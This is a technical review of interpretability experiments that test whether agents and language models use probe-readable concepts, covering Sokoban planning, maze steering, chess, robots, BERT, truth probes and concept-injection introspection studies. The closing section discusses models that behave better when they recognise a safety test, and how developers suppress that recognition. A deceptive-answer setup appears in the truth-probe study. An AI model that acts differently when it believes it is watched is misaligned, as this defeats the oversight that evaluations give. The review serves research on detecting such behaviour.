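A probe that always answered "never" would be right for most squares, so the researchers averaged the F1 scores for the five answers instead of using plain accuracy. An F1 score is high only if the probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. For the agent's approach direction, they report an average of 0.85 for a one-square probe on the third layer and 0.23 for a probe on the raw contents of the square. With a 3-by-3 patch of squares as input, the averages are 0.90 and 0.46.

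The one-square baseline was bound to do badly, because knowing that a square is empty barely helps predict whether the agent will cross it. More informatively, using nine squares instead of one doubled the baseline's score but added little to the probe's, so the network had already gathered most of the relevant information at the square itself.

The probe's predictions, drawn as arrows across the whole board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, a route first goes through a corridor where the agent could not get behind the box to push it, then changes to a longer one that works.

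Bush and colleagues also built 80 levels that require foresight. One box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the game. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra computing time for corridors of length 2, one extra step for length 4, two for length 10 and three for length 14. This is consistent with the route growing back from the far end by a few squares per tick.

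### Inserting a different plan

To test whether the agent acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long path to the solution. The unedited agent takes the short one. In half of the levels, the agent chooses between paths for itself, and in the other half it chooses between paths for a box.

The edit added a probe's weight vector for the desired answer to the agent's memory at a square. At every step, it added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. It also added the vector for the long route's direction at that route's first square, or at the box's starting square, until the agent had made that move. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each kind of level had 200 examples, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The control used random vectors, taken from untrained probes and scaled to a similar length. The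 table gives average success rates over five probes, with standard deviations for the random vectors.

| Layer edited | Agent's walk, trained probes | Agent's walk, random vectors | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

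The spread of the random results is a reason for caution. With an average of 27.8 percent and a standard deviation of 37.9, at least one of the five random probes must have redirected the agent in more than 60 percent of the levels. When there are only two routes, anything that steers the agent away from the short one will tend to send it along the long one. A stricter control would use trained vectors with the wrong meaning, such as "left" in place of "never". The third-layer result for boxes is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

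Leaving out the "never" edits lowered the success rate much more for the agent's walks than for the boxes' routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans its walks largely by avoiding certain squares. If so, most of the success with walks comes from suppressing the old plan rather than inserting a new one.

In a further experiment, researchers used 200 corridor levels that the unedited agent always fails unless it has extra time. They inserted the concept that the agent will step onto the target square at the corridor's entrance. The edited agent could then solve such levels by pushing the nearby box out of the way instead of onto the target. This is stronger evidence because the inserted concept concerns only where the agent will walk, yet it changed what the agent did with the box. The network must have combined the inserted concept with information about the box, much as the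 train network combined an inserted passenger car with a reinforced car in the picture.

The effect also depended on the layer. In the second layer, inserting the vector for the agent's step worked well, while inserting the vector for the box's direction did no better than inserting a random vector. In the third layer, the box vector worked much better than the step vector. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network checks for conflicts between the agent's path and the boxes before the third layer, and still revises the boxes' routes in the third layer.

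### Does the agent plan?

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. The probes support the first condition and the insertions support the third. The evidence for evaluation is weaker, and consists mainly of the results on corridor length and selected examples in which a bad route disappears. Bush and colleagues also found that the concepts became readable at about the stage of training when extra computing time began to help. This is weak evidence, because many abilities improve together early in training.

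Circuit-level work fills much of this gap. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined a separately trained agent with the same architecture, which plays on 10-by-10 boards. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had earlier used probes to find this agent's plans, but the 2025 paper found that a probe is often unnecessary. The three layers have 96 channels, each with one number per square, and many channels stand for a direction. If a "box right" channel is high at a square, the agent will push a box right from there.

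They labelled 59 channels as carrying the paths of boxes or of the agent, and tested the labels by removal. Setting a channel to zero would produce unusual activations, so they erased only its stored value from the previous step and let the network recompute the channel from the previous observation. The channel could still respond to the board but could no longer hold a plan over time. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

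Next they edited channels to change the action the agent was about to take. Editing the box channels succeeded in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for a probe's direction. For the agent's own movements, the success rates were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes had found a predictive representation, not a causal one, because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. That conclusion is fair for the agent's movements but too strong for the boxes, where the two methods differ by less than four percentage points.

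The highest scores, 98.9 and 99.7 percent, came from two groups of channels that represent the next action. These channels are close to the output, so the scores confirm the labels but provide little evidence about planning.

The weights show how a plan comes about:

1. Filters that respond to boxes and targets switch on path channels in the squares next to them.
2. Other filters extend each path by one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
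3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same filters carry these values back along the path and erase it, so another path can take over.
4. Where two paths leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

They tested parts of this account by changing the network's connections. After they removed the connections between "box down" and "box right", two equally good paths both stayed active. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, far larger than any it had trained on. They found the same kinds of filter in four other agents trained from different starting points.

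By Bush and colleagues' definition, the agent plans, although it evaluates paths narrowly. It discards paths that hit obstacles and otherwise tends to keep the path that connects first. It therefore usually prefers shorter paths, which connect sooner, without counting their steps. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. They also call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The experiments support the claim that the agent searches, but it only ever has one goal in Sokoban, so they show little about how such a system might come to pursue a different one.

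### Redirecting a maze agent

The earlier paper *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent with two possible goals. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent's network to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads toward the top-right corner. A simple classifier that used three distances in the maze predicted which it would do with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese.

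A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. The researchers inspected the grids and found 11 channels with high values near the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the move mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

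Changing a single activation could redirect the agent. When the researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5, the agent often walked to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this more generally, they took the cheese out of the maze, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading there. In small mazes, this averaged 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. Even with a probability of 0.65 for each right move, an agent would complete a ten-step path without error only about 1 percent of the time. Squares were harder to target in larger mazes and when they were far from the path to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

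To remove the cheese signal, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, with the agent at its starting square, and took the difference in the whole layer's activations. They subtracted this "cheese vector" while the agent moved through the maze. At the starting square the result is true by construction, since

*h*(cheese) − [*h*(cheese) − *h*(no cheese)] = *h*(no cheese)

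and the later layers receive exactly what they would receive in a maze without cheese. The informative result is that the same vector still worked elsewhere in the maze. In tests on 100 mazes, it made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese where the paths part. A vector from one maze could also work in another.

Adding the cheese vector, however, had no effect, perhaps because the signal was already as strong as the later layers could use. Adding a second vector, for the top-right corner, drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Turner, one of the researchers, found that subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produces both effects, within limits.

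The study describes the 11 channels as representing a goal, but they may only represent where the cheese is. Subtracting the cheese vector makes the agent behave as if there were no cheese, which is different from making it lose interest in cheese that it still detects. To separate the two, one could look for an edit that stops the agent from approaching the cheese but leaves the cheese's location readable to a newly trained probe. This agent has only one use for the location, so the distinction may not affect its behavior, but it would matter for an agent that also had to avoid some objects or remember them for later.

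A follow-up post, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studied an agent that has to collect several things. It found that strongly negative activations mark the regions of interest, and it did not find a specialised channel for each target. These activations become much more positive once the agent has collected what is there, so setting one to zero in such a network could signal to the later layers that the agent has already collected the target.

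### Chess: from reading to editing

In chess, researchers began by reading concepts without editing them. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* studied AlphaZero, a network that learned chess by playing against itself. It probed each layer at successive stages of training to trace when and where human concepts became readable, but did not test whether AlphaZero used them to choose its moves.

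Such a test matters because a probe can detect a concept that the network does not use. In a smaller study, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained agents on 4-by-5 and 6-by-6 boards and probed them for four concepts, with 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative positions for each. In the smaller agent, the probes first detected having more pieces than the opponent, then a threat to the opponent's queen, and then an available checkmate. In the larger agent, they detected the piece advantage and the checkmate before any training, when the network could not yet have learned to use them.

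The smaller agent learned to play almost perfectly, although a linear probe could barely read from its network whether it was in check at any point in training. Nearly all of its games were drawn, which is the result of perfect play by both sides on this board. The network may detect check in a way that a linear probe misses, or it may play well without the concept.

Later studies intervened. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested whether Leela, a strong chess network, uses its own future moves. The study took puzzles with one best line of play and made a corrupted version of each. It then copied the activations at one square in one layer from the network's run on the corrupted puzzle into its run on the original.

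If Leela looks ahead, the square it will move to after the opponent's reply should already affect its choice of the current move. Corrupting that square did damage comparable to lowering the right move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. The study compared this with the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the current move's target and the square where the two puzzles differ. The average effect of corrupting these squares was much smaller, even though picking the most damaging one in each puzzle favours them.

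However, the copying replaces everything stored at the square, so it doesn't isolate the concept "I will move here next". A better test would be to insert a different future move into the activations and check whether the current move changes to fit it, as in the Sokoban corridors. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), which used the same kind of copying alongside probes, notes that copying may miss effects spread over several components.

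A plan that usually affects the output need not determine it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the look-ahead experiments on puzzles whose solution Leela seems to find and then drop, to test whether look-ahead had failed or had worked and been overridden. It concluded that learned priors can override look-ahead.

*Playing Dumb* (2026) gives a clearer case of concepts that probes can read but the network underuses. It studied Maia-2, which imitates human chess players at different skill levels. Probes for chess concepts worked about as well when Maia-2 imitated weak players as when it imitated strong ones, and a probe trained at one level also worked at others, so the weak moves did not come from missing information.

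The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Maia-2's activations, picked the features most associated with each concept, and amplified them. They set the strength of amplification separately for each concept and skill level, and used randomly chosen features as a control. On new positions, the rate at which Maia-2 ignored the concept fell from 93.7 to 48.6 percent, and its blunder rate fell from 52.5 to 32.1 percent. The later layers can evidently use these concepts when the signal is stronger. Showing that strong play depends on the concepts would also require removing the features at a high skill level and checking whether play gets worse.

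### Single neurons in small control agents

In simple tasks, single neurons sometimes match a concept almost perfectly. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) studied agents that land a simulated spacecraft or play blackjack. Each network has three layers of 64 neurons. The agent's observations are numbers such as height and speed, so the researchers first turned them into concepts, such as "descending fast", by dividing each number's range at the points where the agent's expected reward changes most. They then searched for combinations of these concepts, using "and", "or" and "not", that match the states in which a neuron is active.

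They scored the overlap as Network Dissection does, with 1 for a perfect match, but counted game states instead of pixels. For one neuron in the landing agent, the formula "left leg on the ground and right leg on the ground" scored 0.984. Another neuron scored 0.999, but its formula joins high altitude, fast sideways motion and several other conditions. A high score doesn't always mean that a neuron represents a clear concept, because a neuron that is nearly always active will match any formula that is nearly always true.

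To test whether the neurons cause the agent's behaviour, Jiang and colleagues changed the state of the game. One neuron responds when the craft is to the right of the landing pad. Moving the craft from right to left changed the neuron's value from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent switched from the left engine to the main one. But moving the craft also changes every other neuron that depends on its position, so this result does not show that this neuron caused the switch. Testing that would require changing only the neuron while leaving the craft in place.

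The direct effect of removing a neuron in the last hidden layer can be calculated from its activation and output weights. In an agent that plays blackjack, a neuron that detects hands of 17 to 21 has an activation of 2.04 for a hand of 20. Its weights are 0.37 for "stick" and 0.16 for "hit", so removing it would reduce the advantage of sticking by 2.04 × (0.37 − 0.16), or about 0.43. If the original advantage was smaller than that, the agent would hit instead.

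### When contrasting outcomes finds nothing to steer

Adding a difference of means can fail completely in an agent, even in a tiny environment. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a policy to cross a grid with an upper and a lower route to the goal, then tried to make it prefer one. The contrastive methods compared activations from successful walks along the two routes. Contrastive activation addition used the difference of means, K-Steer followed the gradient of a nonlinear classifier, and COAST reweighted directions by how much activations varied along them for each route.

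| Method | Takes upper route when steered up | Takes lower route when steered down |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random direction | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The contrastive methods fail because the policy has no memory, so its activations depend only on the current observation. At the fork, the activations are identical whether the walk will go up or down, so their difference is zero. The average activations for the two routes differ only because of squares the agent reaches after choosing. A direction built from these averages represents being on the upper route, so it doesn't help the agent choose that route.

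Policy Gradient Steering instead asks which change to the activations would make the rewarded action more likely:

*v* = average of (*G* − *b*) ∇*ₕ* log *π*(*a* | *o*)

Here *π*(*a* | *o*) is the probability of action *a* given observation *o*, *G* is the reward that followed, *b* is a typical reward used for comparison, and the gradient is with respect to the activations *h*. If the probability of going up is 0.43, slightly raising the score for "up" increases the log-probability of going up at a rate of 0.57 and decreases that of going down at a rate of 0.43. The two gradients therefore differ even though the activations are the same. The method scales *v* and adds it to the activations at every step.

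The result leaves open whether contrasts can find plans in other settings. In Sokoban, different boards lead to different plans, and the agent's memory holds a plan before the agent acts on it. In the grid, chance determines which route the agent takes at the fork, so there is no concept "I will take the upper route" to read at that point. Policy Gradient Steering optimises behaviour directly, so its success is not evidence of such a concept either. Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that a behavioural effect doesn't establish what a vector means.

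In chess, they fitted separate vectors for three tactics (forks, pins and skewers) to Maia-1500, a network that imitates players of a given rating, using 40 puzzles for each tactic. On its own, each vector made the right move in its kind of puzzle about 1.5 times as likely on average. With all three active, the right move became about 2.2 times as likely, so at least some of the vectors helped with tactics other than their own. The vectors probably share something more general, such as a preference for forcing moves, so calling one of them "the fork vector" would be misleading.

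In simulated football, the method was less reliable. A passing vector raised the completed passes of one team that rarely passes from 6.0 to 29.8 per match, while a random vector of the same strength had no such effect. But vectors fitted to four teams' own matches for three behaviours increased the targeted behaviour in only five of the 12 combinations and decreased it in the other seven. One team's completed passes fell from 70.2 to 28.2 per match. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between matches.

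### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* that the relevant concepts for these models often describe what an action will do, such as how high a mug will be after the next movement. They tested one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, on a simulated task of putting two mugs on two plates. The model plans eight small actions at a time.

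An ordinary linear probe explained about 96 percent of the variation in each mug's current height. It explained only 62 to 64 percent of the variation in height eight actions later, which is unsurprising, since it had no information about which of 32 candidate action sequences the robot would carry out. Jeong and colleagues then gave the probe the actions as well and let their effect depend on the model's activations, because, for example, raising the gripper lifts a mug only if the gripper is holding it. This probe explained about 95 percent of the variation in the later height.

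They then tried to change the outcome by moving the last layer's activations in various directions. The table shows the median difference in outcome, in millimetres, between pushing the activations forward along each direction and pushing them equally far backward. Positive numbers mean the outcome changed as intended.

| Direction | Raise white mug | Raise yellow-and-white mug | Bring white mug closer to its plate |
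|---|---|---|---|
| Best direction according to the simulator | +12.9 | +11.6 | +12.3 |
| Action-dependent probe, traced back through the model's output stage | +12.9 | +11.2 | +11.9 |
| Action-dependent probe alone | +2.1 | +5.5 | +7.6 |
| Ordinary probe | −2.2 | −2.1 | −11.3 |
| Random | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.8 |

Steering with the ordinary probe moved all three outcomes the wrong way, even though the probe could read the mugs' current heights almost perfectly. The successful direction also depends on how the model turns activations into actions. In effect, it points toward activations that produce the actions the probe predicts will raise the mug. This gives good control, but it doesn't show that the model uses the mug's future height to choose its actions.

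Jeong and colleagues also repeated the edit each time the robot planned its next movements. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was 9 centimetres from the white mug when they steered toward it, 11.8 without steering and 20 when they steered away. Steering toward the other mug brought the gripper to within 24.1 centimetres of it, compared with 26.9 without steering. The edits shifted the robot's path by a few centimetres, but it still headed for the white mug.

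## Do language models use the concepts that probes can read from them?

By 2020, probes could read a great deal of grammar from BERT. To test whether BERT relied on this information to predict words, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed one grammatical property at a time from its representations.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove a property from BERT's last-layer vector for each word, one probe direction at a time, and then passed the result to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, it removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word 94 percent of the time, because this version of the experiment included the word itself in the input.

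| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
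| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing the property was close to zero (absolute value about 0.09, p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy for a property does not predict how much the model depends on it.

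That conclusion depends partly on how we measure readability. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy in the table, but it is only 7 points higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If we rank the properties by this improvement instead, the correlation with the damage rises to about 0.77. Six properties are too few for either correlation to be reliable, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence.

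Even for phrase boundaries, the evidence that BERT uses the concept is clear only for the last layer and for visible words. When the researchers hid the word, as BERT's training does, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7 percent to 56.9 and 56.2, slightly more than random deletion did. The middle layers mattered most for phrase boundaries in that setting, so BERT may make some use of the boundaries before the last layer.

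Removing the coarse part of speech affected some kinds of words far more than others. Accuracy at predicting hidden words fell from 78 to 4 percent for conjunctions and from 82 to 17 percent for determiners, such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent for nouns. The model predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" instead of "and", "of" and "a". The large drop for conjunctions makes sense because there are only a few of them, so knowing that the missing word is a conjunction nearly determines which word it is.

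The figures for grammatical role are much harder to interpret, because BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions and the model could do almost nothing after 738 random ones were deleted. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. When they used INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted removal for both grammatical role and detailed part of speech. With LEACE, which needed to remove at most 45 directions, word accuracy was 86.8 percent without grammatical role and 71.0 percent without detailed part of speech, compared with about 94 percent after random deletion. BERT seems to use both properties, but removing grammatical role lowers accuracy by 7 points with LEACE, compared with 87 with INLP.

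### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction can mix information the model uses with information it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model statements on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it preferred "True" or "False". Their probe was a direction in layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

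They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the layer's activations as a combination of 16,384 features, then ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used |*w · d*|, which measures how closely a feature's direction *d* lines up with the probe's weights *w*. The other used the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the feature's strength would change the gap between the scores for "True" and "False".

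The rankings had little in common. Only 12 of the probe's top 100 features were also among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive, though chance would put fewer than one feature in both groups. The top 16 of each ranking shared 2 features, and the rank correlation was 0.10.

Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted sets of features from the activations and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of answers with 16 features and 27 percent with 54. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it.

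The gap is smaller on new data. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent. Removing more shared features didn't always flip more answers. The flip rate peaked at 31 percent with 96 features and fell to 10 percent with 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

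Removing the features did not make the model honest. In one run with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had initially answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. The removal flipped 12 percent of the "True" answers and 4 percent of the "False" ones, so it did push answers toward "False", but less lopsidedly than the raw counts suggest. A model that followed the instruction to deceive would have scored close to zero, but this one scored 40 percent before the removal. The features may therefore have more to do with answering "True" than with deception.

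In a further comparison, the researchers removed several sets of 16 features, and also the probe's whole direction:

| What was removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | not given |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
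| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The second row suggests that the paper's title is too strong. A feature's contribution to the probe's output is its strength multiplied by its alignment with the probe's weights. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 5 contributes 1. The researchers chose that row's features by their contribution to the probe's output, without looking at the model's answers, and removing them flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. So the features that contribute most to the probe's output on these statements are a fairly good guide to what the model uses, even though the probe's weights are a poor one.

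### Tracing a probe's score back through the network

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces where a probe's score comes from. It replaces the fully connected part of each layer with an approximation built from sparse features, whose influence can be followed from layer to layer. Such tracing normally starts from the next word's score and works backward to the features that raised it. The paper's method, concept-targeted attribution, starts from the probe's score instead.

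They traced both scores for each prompt, then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces, or in both. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Concept | Probe score before | Probe score without probe-only features | Next word changed: probe-only features removed | Next word changed: word-only features removed | Next word changed: shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
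| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | 92% | 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 100% | 67% |

Removing the probe-only features never changed the next word, except when the concept was truthfulness. The researchers conclude that representing a concept and generating text rely on separable circuits. But the way they chose the features makes this result likely. The trace for the next word keeps the features that account for 80 percent of the estimated effect on its score, so the probe-only features were already estimated to matter little for that word. The result is useful confirmation that the estimates are good, but it doesn't show that the model ignores toxicity.

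Removing the shared features gives better evidence of use. It lowered the toxicity score by 66 points and changed the next word in 38 percent of cases, so some of what makes toxicity readable also helps to choose the next word. The next word is also a narrow measure of use. In the paper's example, a harassment report quotes an insult and continues "The platform", after which the model may predict "removed". The insult could still affect what the model writes several sentences later.

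Changing a probe's prediction is often easier than changing the model's answer. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) asked language models which of five personality traits each of 60 questionnaire statements describes. Setting trait-selective neurons to extreme values changed a probe's prediction to the target trait in up to about 80 percent of cases. The same edits changed the model's answer to the target trait in at most about 50 percent of cases, and sometimes changed it to a different trait. The edits were large, affecting the top 30 percent of neurons.

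### Removing, inserting and swapping "dog"

In *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran all three kinds of edit on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that answers questions about recordings. They translated the output weights for the word "dog" back into a direction in earlier layers instead of training a probe. The translation used the average effect of a small change in each of those layers on a late one.

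The direction separated barking from other sounds even when the task did not require the model to recognize barking. When the model was prompted to reply "ready" to every sound, the AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.99 when the model had to name the species.

To test whether the model uses the concept when it does matter, they asked for the species and edited a single activation vector in layer 24 of the model's 28, just before the answer:

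- Removing the dog component changed 14 of 191 "dog" answers. Reversing it, which is closer to inserting the opposite, changed 53.
- Adding the direction to recordings of other sounds, at 6 percent of the activation's length, turned 20 of 180 answers into "dog". A "vehicle" direction of the same length did this in none of the 180 cases, and a random one in 1.
- Swapping the dog and cat components, at one and a half times full strength, changed 93 of 191 "dog" answers to "cat", but only 1 of 190 "cat" answers to "dog".

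The insertion result is the clearest of these because the controls had almost no effect. It is odd that the swap failed to turn cats into dogs, since at full strength it changed the gap between the two scores by similar amounts in both directions (4.8 points for dogs and 4.4 for cats). The gap may have been larger for cats before the swap.

The dog direction did no better than the controls when the question was whether the sound came from an animal, even though a person who thought they heard a dog would also say "animal". The train classifier failed in a similar way when it didn't treat an inserted passenger car as evidence that a train isn't empty. The dog direction was built from the word "dog", so it may represent being about to say "dog" more than it represents a dog. But it also raised the score for "bark" when the question was about the type of sound, which is evidence against this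 explanation, though the increase was much smaller than for "dog" in the species task. Another possibility is that the edit comes too late because the model has already determined by layer 24 whether it heard an animal.

### Asking a model whether it notices an inserted concept

Most insertion experiments check whether the output moves toward the concept. If we insert "bread" in a late layer of a language model, we would expect the model to write about bread. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested the company's own Claude models less directly. They told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The word "bread" alone doesn't supply the answer "yes", so to give that answer the model has to respond to the presence of an edit.

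They built a vector for each of 50 words by recording the model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracting the average for other words. When they injected these vectors at the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. It did so before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never reported one.

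An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To test this, the researchers injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. They also considered that a model steered toward bread might claim to detect a thought because the claim gives it an opening to mention bread. When they invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still reported injections in 18 percent of 50 trials.

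Later work on open models suggests that models detect injections much more often than they identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent responses at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. Llama's figures were 31.7 and 12.9 percent. Qwen guessed "apple" in 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong guesses.

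If the models could read the injected concept, their wrong guesses would probably be related to it, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual, and that they give the right names because ordinary steering makes them more likely to say the concept's name. In another experiment, they put the concept word into the model's earlier reply. This raised the rate of correct names more than the rate of detection, which fits their explanation.

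They also found more bias toward "yes" than Anthropic had found. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, an injected Qwen said it felt as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and agreed in 16.3 percent of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate at which it said that it had received an injection itself, so Qwen did detect some injections, but far fewer than it reported.

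Bias toward "yes" cannot easily explain the results from Gemma3-27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). For 23.3 percent of the pairs drawn from easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when researchers added the difference between the two concepts and when they subtracted it. A single "yes" direction should not produce reports in both cases. The researchers traced detection to features that normally promote the answer "no" and that become less active when earlier features respond to the injection. Naming the concept relied mostly on other parts of the network, in later layers. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model reported injections about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one.

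All of these studies used another language model to grade the answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by injecting a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and having the model name the position or answer "none". The score depends only on the first word of the answer. Three open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, found the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the positions. They failed to find it when the injected concept was replaced with a random vector of the same length, or with the concept's word in the text.

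Zou and colleagues calculated these averages using only the 300 concepts that had worked best in a separate calibration. The models also gave many false alarms in some versions of the test. With the digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 percent of trials without an injection. Still, the test leaves little doubt that these models can report something about where an edit occurred, though it does not require them to identify the injected concept.

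Another of Anthropic's experiments is more informative about whether models use an inserted concept. The researchers added an out-of-place word, such as "bread", to Claude's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually said it had been an accident. When they inserted the concept "bread" into the activations before the word appeared, Claude more often said it had meant it, and sometimes invented a reason. Inserting the concept afterwards had no similar effect. Claude's answer therefore depended on what its activations had contained before the word appeared, which is hard to explain as a general push toward bread. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly past the middle of the model, whereas detecting an injection worked best two-thirds of the way through, so the two probably involve different mechanisms.

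### Suppressing the concept of being tested

A model that detects a safety test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. If the model's activations represent "this is a test", developers can subtract that concept from them and see whether the behaviour changes. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post about Anthropic's introspection study, Anthropic did this when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

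If harmful behaviour increases after the subtraction, but not after subtracting other vectors of the same length, the model's recognition of the test was probably reducing that behaviour. If nothing changes, a refit test would help to show whether the edit removed the concept. The model may stop mentioning that it is being tested even if the edit leaves that information in place.

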